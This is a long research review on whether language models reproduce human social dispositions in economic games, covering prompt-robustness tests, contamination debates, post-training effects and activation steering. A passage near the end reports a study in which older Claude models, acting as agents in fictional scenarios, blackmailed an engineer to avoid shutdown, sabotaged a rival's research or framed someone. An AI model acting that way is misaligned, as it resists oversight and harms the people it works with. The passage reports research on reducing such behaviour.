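Bin Tareaf applied changes like these systematically in SILICA, a test suite released in August 2026. It covers the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the public-goods game with and without punishment, a set of one-shot bargaining games, the 11–20 game and the naming game. Twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, completed 9,115 runs. In each run, all the players were copies of the same model.

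In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for one point less than the other also gets 20 bonus points. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People most often ask for 17.

To decide whether a model matched people, Bin Tareaf used an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test looks for a difference, so a small and noisy experiment may fail to find one and appear to show a match. An equivalence test requires the data to rule out any difference larger than a margin. If $\bar{y}$ is the model's average, $\theta$ the human anchor and $\varepsilon$ the margin, the model passes when

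$$\text{90\% confidence interval of } (\bar{y} - \theta) \subseteq [-\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon].$$

The margin was 0.05 for ultimatum offers and dictator gifts, 0.07 for the trust game and 0.10 for public-goods contributions, all as fractions of the money available. A model whose ultimatum offers average 0.42, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.43, matches the human anchor of 0.40, but a model that averages 0.40 with an interval from 0.33 to 0.47 does not, because its interval extends beyond the margin.

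Two other measures summarize what happens when the prompt changes. The range is the gap between the versions $c$ of a game with the highest and lowest averages:

$$\Delta_{\max} = \max_c \bar{y}_c - \min_c \bar{y}_c.$$

Sign stability is the share of prompt versions in which a model's effect has the same direction as the human one. For example, people's contributions fall over ten rounds. If a model's contributions also fall under the standard prompt and three of six altered ones, its sign stability is 4/7, or 0.57.

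A large range across versions isn't always a fault, because people asked to play a selfish character would presumably contribute less too. Adding versions can also widen the range but never narrow it. Sign stability, meaning whether the effect keeps the same direction across versions, is a better test of whether a disposition survives.

### Starting like people and ending differently

The models matched people mainly at the beginning of a game.

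| What people do | Models that do the same |
|---|---|
| Contribute about half of their points in the first public-goods round | 8 of 11 |
| Contribute about 15% in the tenth round | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperate in 20–50% of prisoner's dilemma rounds | 0 of 12 |
| Cooperate less as the dilemma goes on | 3 of 12 |
| Offer 40% in the ultimatum game | 1 of 12 |
| Give 28% in the dictator game | 0 of 12 |
| Settle on a shared name in the naming game | 10 of 12 |

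Even the eight matches in the first row are weak evidence, because half is the obvious round number and a model that always picks it will match any human average near it. Qwen3-14B's contributions averaged half in both the first and the last round, with no variation between runs.

People's contributions fall largely because many people contribute only as long as others do. A simple simulated player that follows this rule went from contributing 48% of its points to 7% in the same game. Of the eleven language models, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same, and only Qwen3-32B contributed less, dropping from 15% to nothing. A group of identical players may lack the free riders who set off the decline in human groups, so mixing different models might produce a more human pattern.

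In human experiments, contributions rise when players can pay to punish each other. Contributions fell in four of the nine models that could be compared, by as much as 53% of a player's points. The models that spent the most on punishment had the largest declines, and the two that never punished anyone contributed the same as before.

Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of models respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. That may be right, but several models had little room to raise their contributions, as people do. Without punishment, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 were already contributing 99% and 97% of their points in the last round. The amounts spent on punishment also don't show whom the agents punished. If they fined generous players, contributing less would be a sensible response.

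### Same information, different layout

Bin Tareaf compared each altered prompt with the standard one, separately for each model and game. Representation-level changes, which present the same information differently, significantly shifted behavior in 8 of 71 comparisons. Design-level changes, which alter what the model is told, did so in 56 of 111, so most of the significant shifts came from changes in content.

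Both rates are approximate. Most altered prompts had only ten runs, so the tests could miss modest shifts. But the totals leave out comparisons in which every run gave the same result, such as when a model cooperated 100% of the time under both prompts. Excluding these cases makes the models look more changeable than they were.

Some layout changes had large effects even though they added no information about the game. Listing the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation from 85% to about 27%, and Llama 3.1's by 40 percentage points. Putting each agent's persona (the description of its character) in a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of naming-game runs in which Phi-3 formed a convention from 90% to zero. The same change raised Qwen2.5-7B's public-goods contributions by 21 points.

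Among the design changes, adding personas and asking for reasoning had the largest effects. A self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B, which is understandable. But asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, which many researchers would consider a neutral instruction, lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Changing the prompt could also reverse a failure. Llama 3.1 never formed a convention under the standard prompt but always did with a self-interested persona.

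Models differed widely. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size from the same developer, cooperated in all of them. Larger models matched people's behavior more closely only in some games. In the 11–20 game, the distance between the Qwen3 models' choices and people's fell steadily with model size, from 0.637 for the smallest to 0.062 for the largest, where 0 is a perfect match. But in the public-goods game, the larger Qwen3 models contributed less at the end, while the larger Qwen2.5 model contributed more.

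### When rejecting an offer pays

Changing a game's layout makes recall less likely, but a model can still recognize the game. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the textbook solution to well-known games, whereas people work out an approximation with limited time and attention. If so, models should play famous games as theory prescribes.

The studies that Teo collects don't fit this very well. In one of them, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, though in theory players should never cooperate. If models retrieve their answers, they must also be drawing on experimental results or ordinary advice about fairness. Teo suggests testing for retrieval by paraphrasing games and inventing new ones.

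One of SILICA's altered-payoff games is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, even though defecting only lost points. This behavior is probably a remnant of the ordinary game, in which people often defect in the last round.

In the altered ultimatum game, rejecting an offer earns the responder 40 of the 100 points. A responder who follows the payoffs and one who repeats the usual human cutoff of about 30 would both reject 20 and accept 45, so only offers between 30 and 40 can distinguish them. In the first version of the test, seven of nine models never faced such an offer, because the proposers were copies of the same model and never made one. Bin Tareaf then gave every model the same nine offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50),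 twenty times each, under both the standard and the altered rules.

In this table, the cutoff is the highest offer that a model usually rejected.

| Model | Effect of paying 40 for a rejection |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | Rejected 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted 40 and above |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cutoff rose from 33 to 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | Cutoff rose from 25 to 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | Had no cutoff before; now rejected 10 to 30 and accepted 33 and 37 |
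| Qwen2.5-14B | Cutoff fell from 33 to 10 |
| Mistral 7B | Cutoff fell from 50 to 45 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B | No change |
| Qwen3-8B | Accepted every offer under both rules |
| Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B | Rejected too little and too erratically to have a cutoff |

R1-Distill, the only model in the group with reasoning training, almost always chose the higher payoff. Qwen3-8B ignored the payoffs, taking 10 points every time it could have had 40. Qwen2.5-14B accepted low offers more often when rejecting them began to earn more points.

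Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of recall, because its new cutoff was close to the published human one and made it lose 7 points on an offer of 33 and 3 on an offer of 37. This is plausible, but a model recalling the human cutoff should also use it in the standard game, which is the version it was trained on, and Qwen3-32B didn't. Perhaps the payment made rejection more salient, and the model then filled in a number common in its training data.

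An overall rejection rate would have hidden most of these differences. Six of the nine offers were below 40, so a model that rejected every offer would make the profitable choice two thirds of the time.

No people played the altered version, so there are no human results to compare with. The test can show whether a model is recalling or calculating, but not whether it has a human-like sense of fairness or simply wants points. R1-Distill's choices exactly match those of a responder who doesn't care how much the proposer gets.

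The inequity-aversion formula gives some idea of what people would do. It predicts that a responder with an envy weight of 1 and a guilt weight of 0.25, both within the typical human range, would reject an offer of 33 and accept 37 in the standard game. In the altered game, if the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, the same responder would reject 40 and accept 45, because accepting 40 earns them no more points than rejecting it and leaves them 20 behind the proposer.

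Qwen2.5-7B has these cutoffs. Bin Tareaf counts that model as having moved only part of the way, but a responder gives up nothing by rejecting an offer of 40 when a rejection also pays 40. Qwen2.5-7B may therefore be the most human-like responder of the twelve, although only a single offer supports ranking it above R1-Distill. A smaller payment for rejecting would separate the two models better. If rejecting paid 20, a responder who wanted only points would accept 21, while the responder with human-like weights would reject anything below 39.

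### The naming game and the contamination dispute

Many conventions are arbitrary, since any word can name an object if everyone uses the same one. In the naming game, members of a group are paired at random, and each player chooses a name. Both score points if their names match. Groups of people come to agree on one name even though nobody sees what the whole group is doing.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found that groups of language models, like groups of people, can come to agree on a shared name. Their agents ran on several Llama models and Claude 3.5. Each agent gained 100 points for choosing the same name as its partner, lost 50 for choosing a different one, and saw only its own past rounds. All the models except Llama 2 settled on a name by about the fifteenth round, and agreement still emerged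 with 200 agents or 26 possible names. A small minority that always used a different name could overturn an established one, as it can in human groups.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that this shows conventions emerging. They object that the simulation removes an agent's other names after a successful match, which makes further matches more likely by design. Their main objection is that the models may have recognized the game and reproduced descriptions of it from their training data, which would look the same as a convention emerging.

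To check, they showed the prompt to 14 models ten times each and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg think disguising the names is unlikely to help, because models would still recognize the game's structure. They suggest inventing a completely new game or strictly controlling the training data, and they consider some methods of detecting recall promising, such as examining a model's internal activity. They also point out that people have a version of the same problem. Economics students, for example, reach the textbook outcome of coordination games more often than others.

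In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every model said one player. If the models had been following the textbook advice for two players, which is to stick with the first name that works, a large group would not have reached agreement, because different pairs would have succeeded with different names and never given them up. A memorized rule also wouldn't explain why a minority can overturn a convention, or why groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents sometimes abandoned one without outside pressure.

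The researchers chose the naming game partly because no published result specifies which name should win. They are less confident about the ultimatum game because, in informal trials in early 2024, most models described their choices as following the existing literature.

The reply is a convincing argument against the idea that models follow a memorized script for the whole group. But asking models what they recognize doesn't show what determines their choices. Bin Tareaf also asked models to identify each game, and the models' answers did not predict how they played.

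SILICA's version of the naming game has 24 agents and ten names. With six models, the agents agreed within 50 interactions, the shortest time the test could detect. Five of these models had complete records, which show that both agents in each of the first twenty pairs chose the first name in the list. If the agents had chosen at random, only about one pair in ten would have matched. The agents seemed to agree without negotiating, and Bin Tareaf at first took this as evidence of recall.

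But every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the software replaced unreadable answers with the first name. Bin Tareaf therefore ran a control in which each agent saw its own shuffled list and unreadable answers were replaced with random names. Seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run, but more slowly. The five that had matched immediately now needed 75 to 129 interactions, and Gemma 2 needed 250 instead of 130. Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before.

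The agents therefore did negotiate once the shared list order was gone. Agreeing was easier for them, though, because they tended to favor the same name wherever it appeared in the list. A standard simulation without such preferences takes about 2,076 interactions to agree, 2 to 28 times as many as the models took. A shared preference is unsurprising when all 24 agents are the same model, so a group of different models would make a fairer comparison with people.

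In human groups, a committed minority takes over when it makes up between 21% and 25% of the group. Bin Tareaf could estimate this tipping point for seven models. Two tipped at 20% and the other five at 30% or more, so none fell within the human range. The two at 20% barely missed it, since each agent is about 4% of a group of 24.

### What counts as a robust finding

SILICA grades each claim about models as exploratory, robust or transferable. A claim is exploratory if it holds under the standard prompt in at least one model. It is robust if the human effect keeps its direction in at least 80% of the versions in models from at least three families, and if changing the payoffs doesn't reverse it. It is transferable if it also passes the equivalence test and the transcripts suggest that the models reached the result in the same way as people. Convention formation was the only robust finding,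 and no finding was transferable.

The robust grade is easier to get than it sounds, because an effect can lose most of its size and still earn it if the direction stays the same. The payoff rule is also a poor test of the one finding that passed. In the altered naming game, players score for *mismatching*, so players who care about points should stop agreeing. Models that keep agreeing satisfy the rule even though their behavior doesn't respond to the payoffs. Bin Tareaf set the margins and most of the main outcomes before the first run but added the grades later, which is another reason to give the grades less weight.

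One person designed, ran and analyzed all of this. The one-shot games had only two runs per altered prompt, too few for a statistical test. R1-Distill, the only reasoning model, completed only some of the runs. The human results used for comparison come mostly from university students in Europe, North America and Israel, and some come from a single experiment. In the ultimatum game, Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B both failed the equivalence test by offering 22%, which is not far from the Machiguenga average of 26%.

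### Similar tests on newer commercial models

SILICA's models have at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models might be more stable. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. These are newer and more capable than SILICA's models, though they were no longer the leading models by late 2026. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, 30 times for each version of the prompt. The versions differed in how they presented the players' persona, described the game and displayed earlier rounds.

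The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2* | 77.7* | 36.0* | 7.7* |
| Description of the game | 19.3* | 3.3* | 9.0 | 8.8* |
| Display of earlier rounds | 6.2* | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

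GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain persona and 23.0% with a descriptive version of the same persona. This shift is larger than any SILICA found when reversing the order of the actions, so newer and larger models are not always more stable. Some of the shift may be a response to content, because a descriptive persona can stress a trait that a plain one only mentions. The moral and risk-related descriptions of the game had smaller effects, even though they add content more openly. Ye and colleagues classify these descriptions as changes of representation, while Bin Tareaf classifies the same kind of change as design-level, so totals from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

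The persona's format mattered less when the models played four fixed strategies (tit-for-tat, random choice, always cooperating and always defecting). Switching from the plain to the descriptive persona changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these strategies and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed similar increases against copies, while DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a small decrease. Ye and colleagues conclude that interaction between models can amplify a small difference in the prompt.

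Some of this amplification would appear even if nothing built up from round to round. Suppose one persona makes a model play tit-for-tat and another makes it always defect. Switching from the first persona to the second lowers cooperation from 100% to 0% against a copy, but only from 10% to 0% against a partner who always defects, because tit-for-tat cooperates with that partner only in the first of ten rounds. The average drop across the four fixed strategies is about 66 points, compared with 100 against a copy, even though the personas have the same effect on the model's strategy.

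Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions posted and replied for 15 rounds. They measured how strongly the agents interacted with others who shared their opinions, a possible sign of in-group favoritism. Writing the personas as prose instead of bullet points changed this measure by 0.194 for GPT-5.2 but only 0.002 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model whose cooperation had depended most on the persona's format. A model's stability in one task is therefore weak evidence of its stability in another.

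In the prisoner's dilemma, Ye and colleagues changed the presentation but not the payoffs, so their results don't show whether these models recall published results or calculate from the rules. In the gambling experiments by Mikaelson and colleagues, newer models apparently calculated expected values more often, and rewording hardly changed their choices. Such models would probably choose based on the payoffs in the altered ultimatum game and reject every offer below 40. To test whether fairness affects their choices, researchers would need a version in which fair-minded and purely selfish responders make clearly different choices.

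## Training and internal measurements

Changing a prompt can show whether a disposition holds, but not where it came from. To find its origin, researchers compare models before and after post-training, or examine what happens inside a model as it chooses.

### Two explanations

According to the pretraining explanation, a model learns patterns that recur across many contexts in human text. People repay favors in novels, news stories and advice columns, so the training text describes reciprocity in almost every kind of wording. The rejection of a 20% offer appears mostly in descriptions of the ultimatum game. Models should therefore reproduce reciprocity more reliably than the rejection of low offers when the cover story changes.

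According to the post-training explanation, models keep the dispositions that suit an assistant. Developers reward fair and cooperative answers but have little reason to reward a model for shielding a guilty brother or paying to hurt someone. Fairness and cooperation should therefore last, while favoritism and spite should fade, however common they are in human text.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about a base model and the assistant that developers make from it.

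| Disposition | Pretraining explanation | Post-training explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fair division and cooperation | About equally strong in both | Stronger in the assistant |
| Kin favoritism | About equally strong in both | Weaker in the assistant |
| Revenge and costly punishment | About equally strong in both | Weaker in the assistant |
| Effects found mainly in reports of experiments | Shallow in both | Depends on whether they suit an assistant |

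Both could be partly right, because post-training starts from what pretraining supplied. A common method rewards a model for answers that people like and penalizes it for drifting too far from the base model. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $x$, $r(x)$ is the reward for that answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

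Suppose that after a partner defects, a base model retaliates 60% of the time and forgives 40% of the time. If forgiving earns 1 more unit of reward and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of forgiving by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The model then forgives 83% of the time and retaliates 17% of the time. The formula suggests that post-training makes a disposition rarer without removing it, though real training only approximates the formula.

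### The same decisions before and after post-training

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares how well 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version, predict 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject". They correlated these probabilities with the decisions people made. They also tested the models on one-shot games and on choices between lotteries.

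The table counts the pairs in which each version had the higher correlation. It leaves out pairs in which neither model predicted people well, or in which either model put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the available answers.

| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Whether to buy from a seller who may be lying | 32 | 4 |
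| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The differences in the repeated games were often large. In bargaining, the typical base model's correlation was 0.22 higher than its partner's among models with under 3 billion parameters, and 0.36 higher among those with at least 14 billion. Prompt format doesn't explain the result, since base models still had the higher correlation about five times as often as their partners when both received identical prompts.

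In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models beat base models 61 to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models better at predicting behavior people approve of, but worse at predicting retaliation and other reactions to a partner's earlier behavior.

Alternatively, base models may simply be good at continuing a pattern. Someone who has defected five times in a row will probably defect again, and a model can predict that without capturing reciprocity. This advantage, too, would appear only once there was some history. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing cases where a person's own past moves are the same and only the partner's last move differs. Shapira and colleagues leave open which aspect of repeated play is responsible for the advantage.

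The one-shot results are weaker evidence for the post-training explanation than they appear. The researchers explain them partly by showing that post-training moved the models' predictions closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player could gain by switching alone. But the equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect, which training that rewards cooperative answers would be unlikely to favor. The predictions' correlation with the equilibrium averaged 0.28 for base models and 0.41 for post-trained ones, compared with 0.62 for people's actual choices. The post-trained models may therefore just have become better at reading a payoff table, which would bring their predictions closer to both the equilibrium and people's choices.

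These results concern how models predict people will behave. The standard prompt put the model in the participant's role, so a post-trained model might have given its own choice instead of predicting a person's. But when models were explicitly asked what a human would do, base models still beat post-trained models 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation, about the same as with the standard prompt (101 to 5). Post-training therefore seems to change models' predictions about people as well as the models' own choices.

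Enacted dispositions are harder to compare because a base model continues a text and has no settled character whose choices we could call its own. The nearest equivalent is the probability it assigns to each option in a first-person scenario. Making this comparison for the burglary case, with a brother and then a stranger as the culprit, would test the explanations of kin favoritism more directly than any of these games.

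The earlier results on in-group bias fit a mixture of the two explanations. Instruction tuning reduced something like spite toward "they" but left something like favoritism toward "we". Filtering the training text also reduced the bias, as the pretraining explanation predicts.

### Internal features that change giving

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it played the dictator game with $100. With no persona, the model gave away 46.4% of the money on average, compared with about 28% for people. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called it "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% when "selfish" replaced "generous".

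Since the two prompts differed by one word, any difference in the model's activations had to come from that word. The researchers analyzed the difference with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a combination of many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and they are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. If $h_{\text{gen}}$ and $h_{\text{self}}$ are the activations at the end of the two prompts and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the feature's score is

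$$A_i = (h_{\text{gen}} - h_{\text{self}}) \cdot d_i.$$

A large positive score means the generous prompt moves the model strongly in that feature's direction. The researchers repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, such as dividing $20 or replacing "generous" with "prosocial". They kept features that scored among the strongest in their layer with the same sign every time, and then selected the top 2,048, which is 0.024% of all features.

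To test whether these features affect giving, they ran the model on the generous prompt but replaced some of the features' values with those from the selfish prompt. The largest drop in giving, 10.3 percentage points, came from replacing the values of 328 features that are relatively more active on multi-step reasoning tasks, such as math word problems. This was more than a third of the gap between the two personas. Replacing 327 features more associated with judgments about sentiment and stereotypes lowered giving by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6. The reverse swap raised giving under the selfish prompt.

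Zhang and colleagues also combined the features into a single steering vector and added it to the model's activations with no persona in the prompt. They then used the same vector in other games. Without steering, the model invested 16.4% of its money in the trust game. Steering toward generosity raised this to 43.2%, and steering toward selfishness lowered it to 2.8%. Contributions to the public good and offers in the ultimatum game also moved in the expected directions.

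This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same internal features in several games, but it is less clear that those features represent altruism. The generous persona raised giving by only 2.7 points over the model's default, while the selfish persona lowered it by 24.3, so the features may mostly reflect the model's response to being told to be selfish. Steering toward generosity also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as a responder. A responder who cared about the proposer would accept less, so this steering seems to push the model toward even splits more than toward kindness.

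A simpler possibility is that steering changes which number the model prefers, without any consideration of the other player. In all of these games, the model answered with a single number, and a larger number was always more generous or fair-minded. Some of the identified features also promote words such as "zero", "split" and "50".

The researchers partly checked whether the vector raises every number by steering the model on three short puzzles with numerical answers, such as the price of a ball that costs $10 less than a bat. The answers hardly changed, so it doesn't. But steering may have less effect on a puzzle with a correct answer than on a division of $100, where any split is allowed. A better control would be to ask the model how much it would keep, because steering toward generosity should lower that number.

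The experiment also doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because it used only a post-trained model. We would expect the default gift of nearly half if post-training had made the model generous, but the base version of Llama might give just as much.

### Steering agents in social simulations

Researchers who simulate people with language models usually control an agent's character by describing it in the prompt. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the model's activations works better. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on four tasks: choosing between a certain 50 tokens and a gamble, responding to ultimatum offers, listing uses for a brick and suggesting improvements to a stapler.

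The researchers compared prompts with two kinds of steering. One amplifies features from a sparse autoencoder. The other uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to detect a trait, such as willingness to take risks, in a model's activations. The direction the probe learns can then serve as a steering vector.

Steering with either probes or the autoencoder often changed behavior more effectively than a basic persona prompt. The advantage shrank when the prompt included worked examples or told the model to reason step by step. Probes gave finer control over a trait the researchers had chosen in advance, while the autoencoder could also find traits they hadn't thought to look for. Steering is therefore a useful alternative to prompting for simulations, though it may not be necessary if the prompt is good.

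These results are weaker evidence about altruism than the label implies. Fan and colleagues measure altruism by whether an agent accepts or rejects an ultimatum offer, but accepting 10 tokens out of 100 may reflect either kindness to the proposer or self-interest. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the supposedly generous direction made the model demand more as a responder. Two studies could therefore both report increased altruism while pushing the same choice in opposite directions.

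### What a causal feature adds

Even a close match between a model's behavior and people's doesn't show that the same mechanism produces both. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, found that a model with adjustable levels of three traits in its prompt could closely match people's choices in ten game roles. But they caution that a good fit doesn't establish that a model captures people's motivations.

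Intervening on a model's internal features can narrow down the mechanism behind its behavior. If changing a small set of features changes how much the model gives, while changing a random set of the same size doesn't, the features in the first set help produce the choice. If the same change also affects how much the model invests in a trust game, the two behaviors probably share a cause, and it is less likely that the model memorized a separate answer for each game. This method also doesn't depend on the reasons a model writes down. That is increasingly important because, as Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Claude and other recent models can do more of their reasoning without putting it into words.

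Steering can't show that a model will apply a disposition in an unfamiliar case. A researcher who adds a generosity vector makes the model treat the situation as one that calls for generosity, which the model would otherwise have to do by itself. A model could have a fairness feature that activates when the prompt mentions dividing $100 but not when two hospital departments have to share a scanner.

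The altruism study used only standard games, so the carry-over between them doesn't show whether the feature plays a role in unfamiliar situations. To find out, researchers could first record, without altering the model, whether the feature becomes active in such situations and whether its activity rises as a division becomes more unfair. Even if it does both, it might not affect the choice, so they would then need to suppress it in the same situations and see whether the behavior changes.

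Steering can also change behavior for the wrong reason. The close-relationship direction in the moral dilemmas may partly have captured a general willingness to break rules, and steering toward sadness may have led models to draw on training text about sad people.

### How far character training carries over

Developers try to train specific dispositions into assistants, and their results show how hard it is to make these dispositions hold outside the situations used in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a serious failure in Anthropic's older models. When acting as autonomous agents in fictional scenarios, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime.

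The obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. The table shows how often the model still misbehaved in the three kinds of test scenario.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behavior in scenarios like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
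| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the most relevant to human dispositions. In the training conversations, the model only advised users who had a dilemma, but in the test it had the dilemma itself and could act on it. The disposition it learned from giving advice carried over to its own actions, in a setting that looked quite different. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of misbehavior, while training on scenarios like the test did not improve results on audits that differed from the test.

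The researchers also had Claude rewrite each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, which explains how Claude should behave and why. When trained on the advice without this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, nearly as often as with no additional training. The researchers suspect that the rewritten answers worked because the model learned the reasons for acting well, which can apply in more situations than an example can.

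Kutasov and colleagues found that training a base model on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and that the benefits of the constitutional documents survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports nearly the opposite for a similar method. Training on documents about badly behaved AIs made the model worse in closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behavior. The two studies used different documents and different models, so we can't tell which difference explains the disagreement.

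Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the success with advice, since most of the methods in the table needed far more text and the simplest barely worked. But carry-over needs to be tested each time, even when a similar method has worked before.

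Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Claude Sonnet 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so the model may have treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

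If the same is true of human dispositions, an assistant's impartiality could be shallow and the favoritism underneath it robust. The models that said they would report a brother were answering a direct moral question, which is close to what post-training covers. To test this, we could put the same burglary into a long task in which an agent called Daniel is sorting a company's security footage and recognizes his brother. If the model reported strangers but not the brother, pretraining would have supplied the favoritism, and post-training would have suppressed it only where a question looked like a test of ethics.

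## A procedure for telling robust from shallow reproduction

The security-footage test would compare two culprits in one unfamiliar setting. Even if the model shielded Daniel's brother there, it might report him when the prompt is in Portuguese or the crime is a car theft. To call a disposition robust, researchers need many such comparisons, and they need to decide how to combine the results before they see them. One way to do this has six steps:

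1. Choose a disposition with strong cross-cultural support.
2. State which way behavior should move, and which results would count against the prediction.
3. Test the disposition as predicted, judged, advised and enacted.
4. Change the test by degrees, from its layout to its payoffs.
5. Give people the same changed items.
6. Score how much of the effect survives, in the model and in people.

SILICA already changes and scores its games in much this way, but no people played its altered versions.

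### Choosing the effect

Kin favoritism is a good candidate because people show it when helping requires sacrifice. *Kinship and altruism* (2007) reports that people from two cultures accepted more physical discomfort for closer relatives, though not in exact proportion to relatedness. In *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity* (2023), Liu, Derrington and colleagues had 51 Chinese and 51 French students divide real money with people they knew. The Chinese students gave more to relatives than the French students did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they gave to non-relatives. A test can therefore be based on the prediction that relatives will get more, but not on a specific amount.

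Even the direction of an effect needs careful wording. In *Generalizability is not optional*, Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019) asked participants to list the 20 people they felt closest to, and then to choose between keeping some money or rice and giving a fixed amount to someone on the list. American students gave up more for people higher on the list. Villagers in Bangladesh and Indonesia did not, and genetic relatedness had no clear effect at any of the three sites. These results are a reason to be more confident that people favor a sibling over a stranger than that they favor a sibling over a cousin. They don't refute favoritism toward relatives over strangers, because the main analysis compared only people on the list, and the list excluded anyone who lived in the participant's household.

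These studies also show what to hold constant. At all three sites, participants gave less to people who were less needy than themselves, so a prompt should make the brother and the stranger equally short of money. Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, found that emotional closeness explained why people travel farther to see some distant relatives than others, but not why they travel farther still for parents, children and siblings. A prompt could therefore also specify that the helper rarely sees any of the possible recipients.

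We therefore predict that a helper will sacrifice more for a sibling than for a stranger when need and benefit are equal. Three results would count against a model: no difference, a difference that disappears when a description of a brother replaces the word "brother", or a difference that persists when helping no longer does the brother any good. We expect the cousin to fall between the sibling and the stranger, but with less confidence.

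### Four questions and graded changes

Each scenario needs four matched prompts, one for each way a disposition can show, because a model's judgments and choices can have the same average while disagreeing in every case. Reblitz-Richardson therefore compares them scenario by scenario. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) asked models whether it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley, then whether they would divert it, and then gave them the same choice as an airplane crash. Many models approved of diverting the trolley but wouldn't do it, or would do it after calling it wrong, and most answered inconsistently again when the trolley became an airplane. A verdict should therefore name the kind of disposition it covers, since a model can be robust in its predictions about families and shallow in its own choices.

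Each changed version should alter one thing and leave the rest alone.

| Change | In a test of kin favoritism |
|---|---|
| Layout | List "keep the money" before "help" instead of after it |
| Paraphrase | Reword the request without changing any fact |
| Cover story | Replace an unpaid dental bill with a damaged fishing boat |
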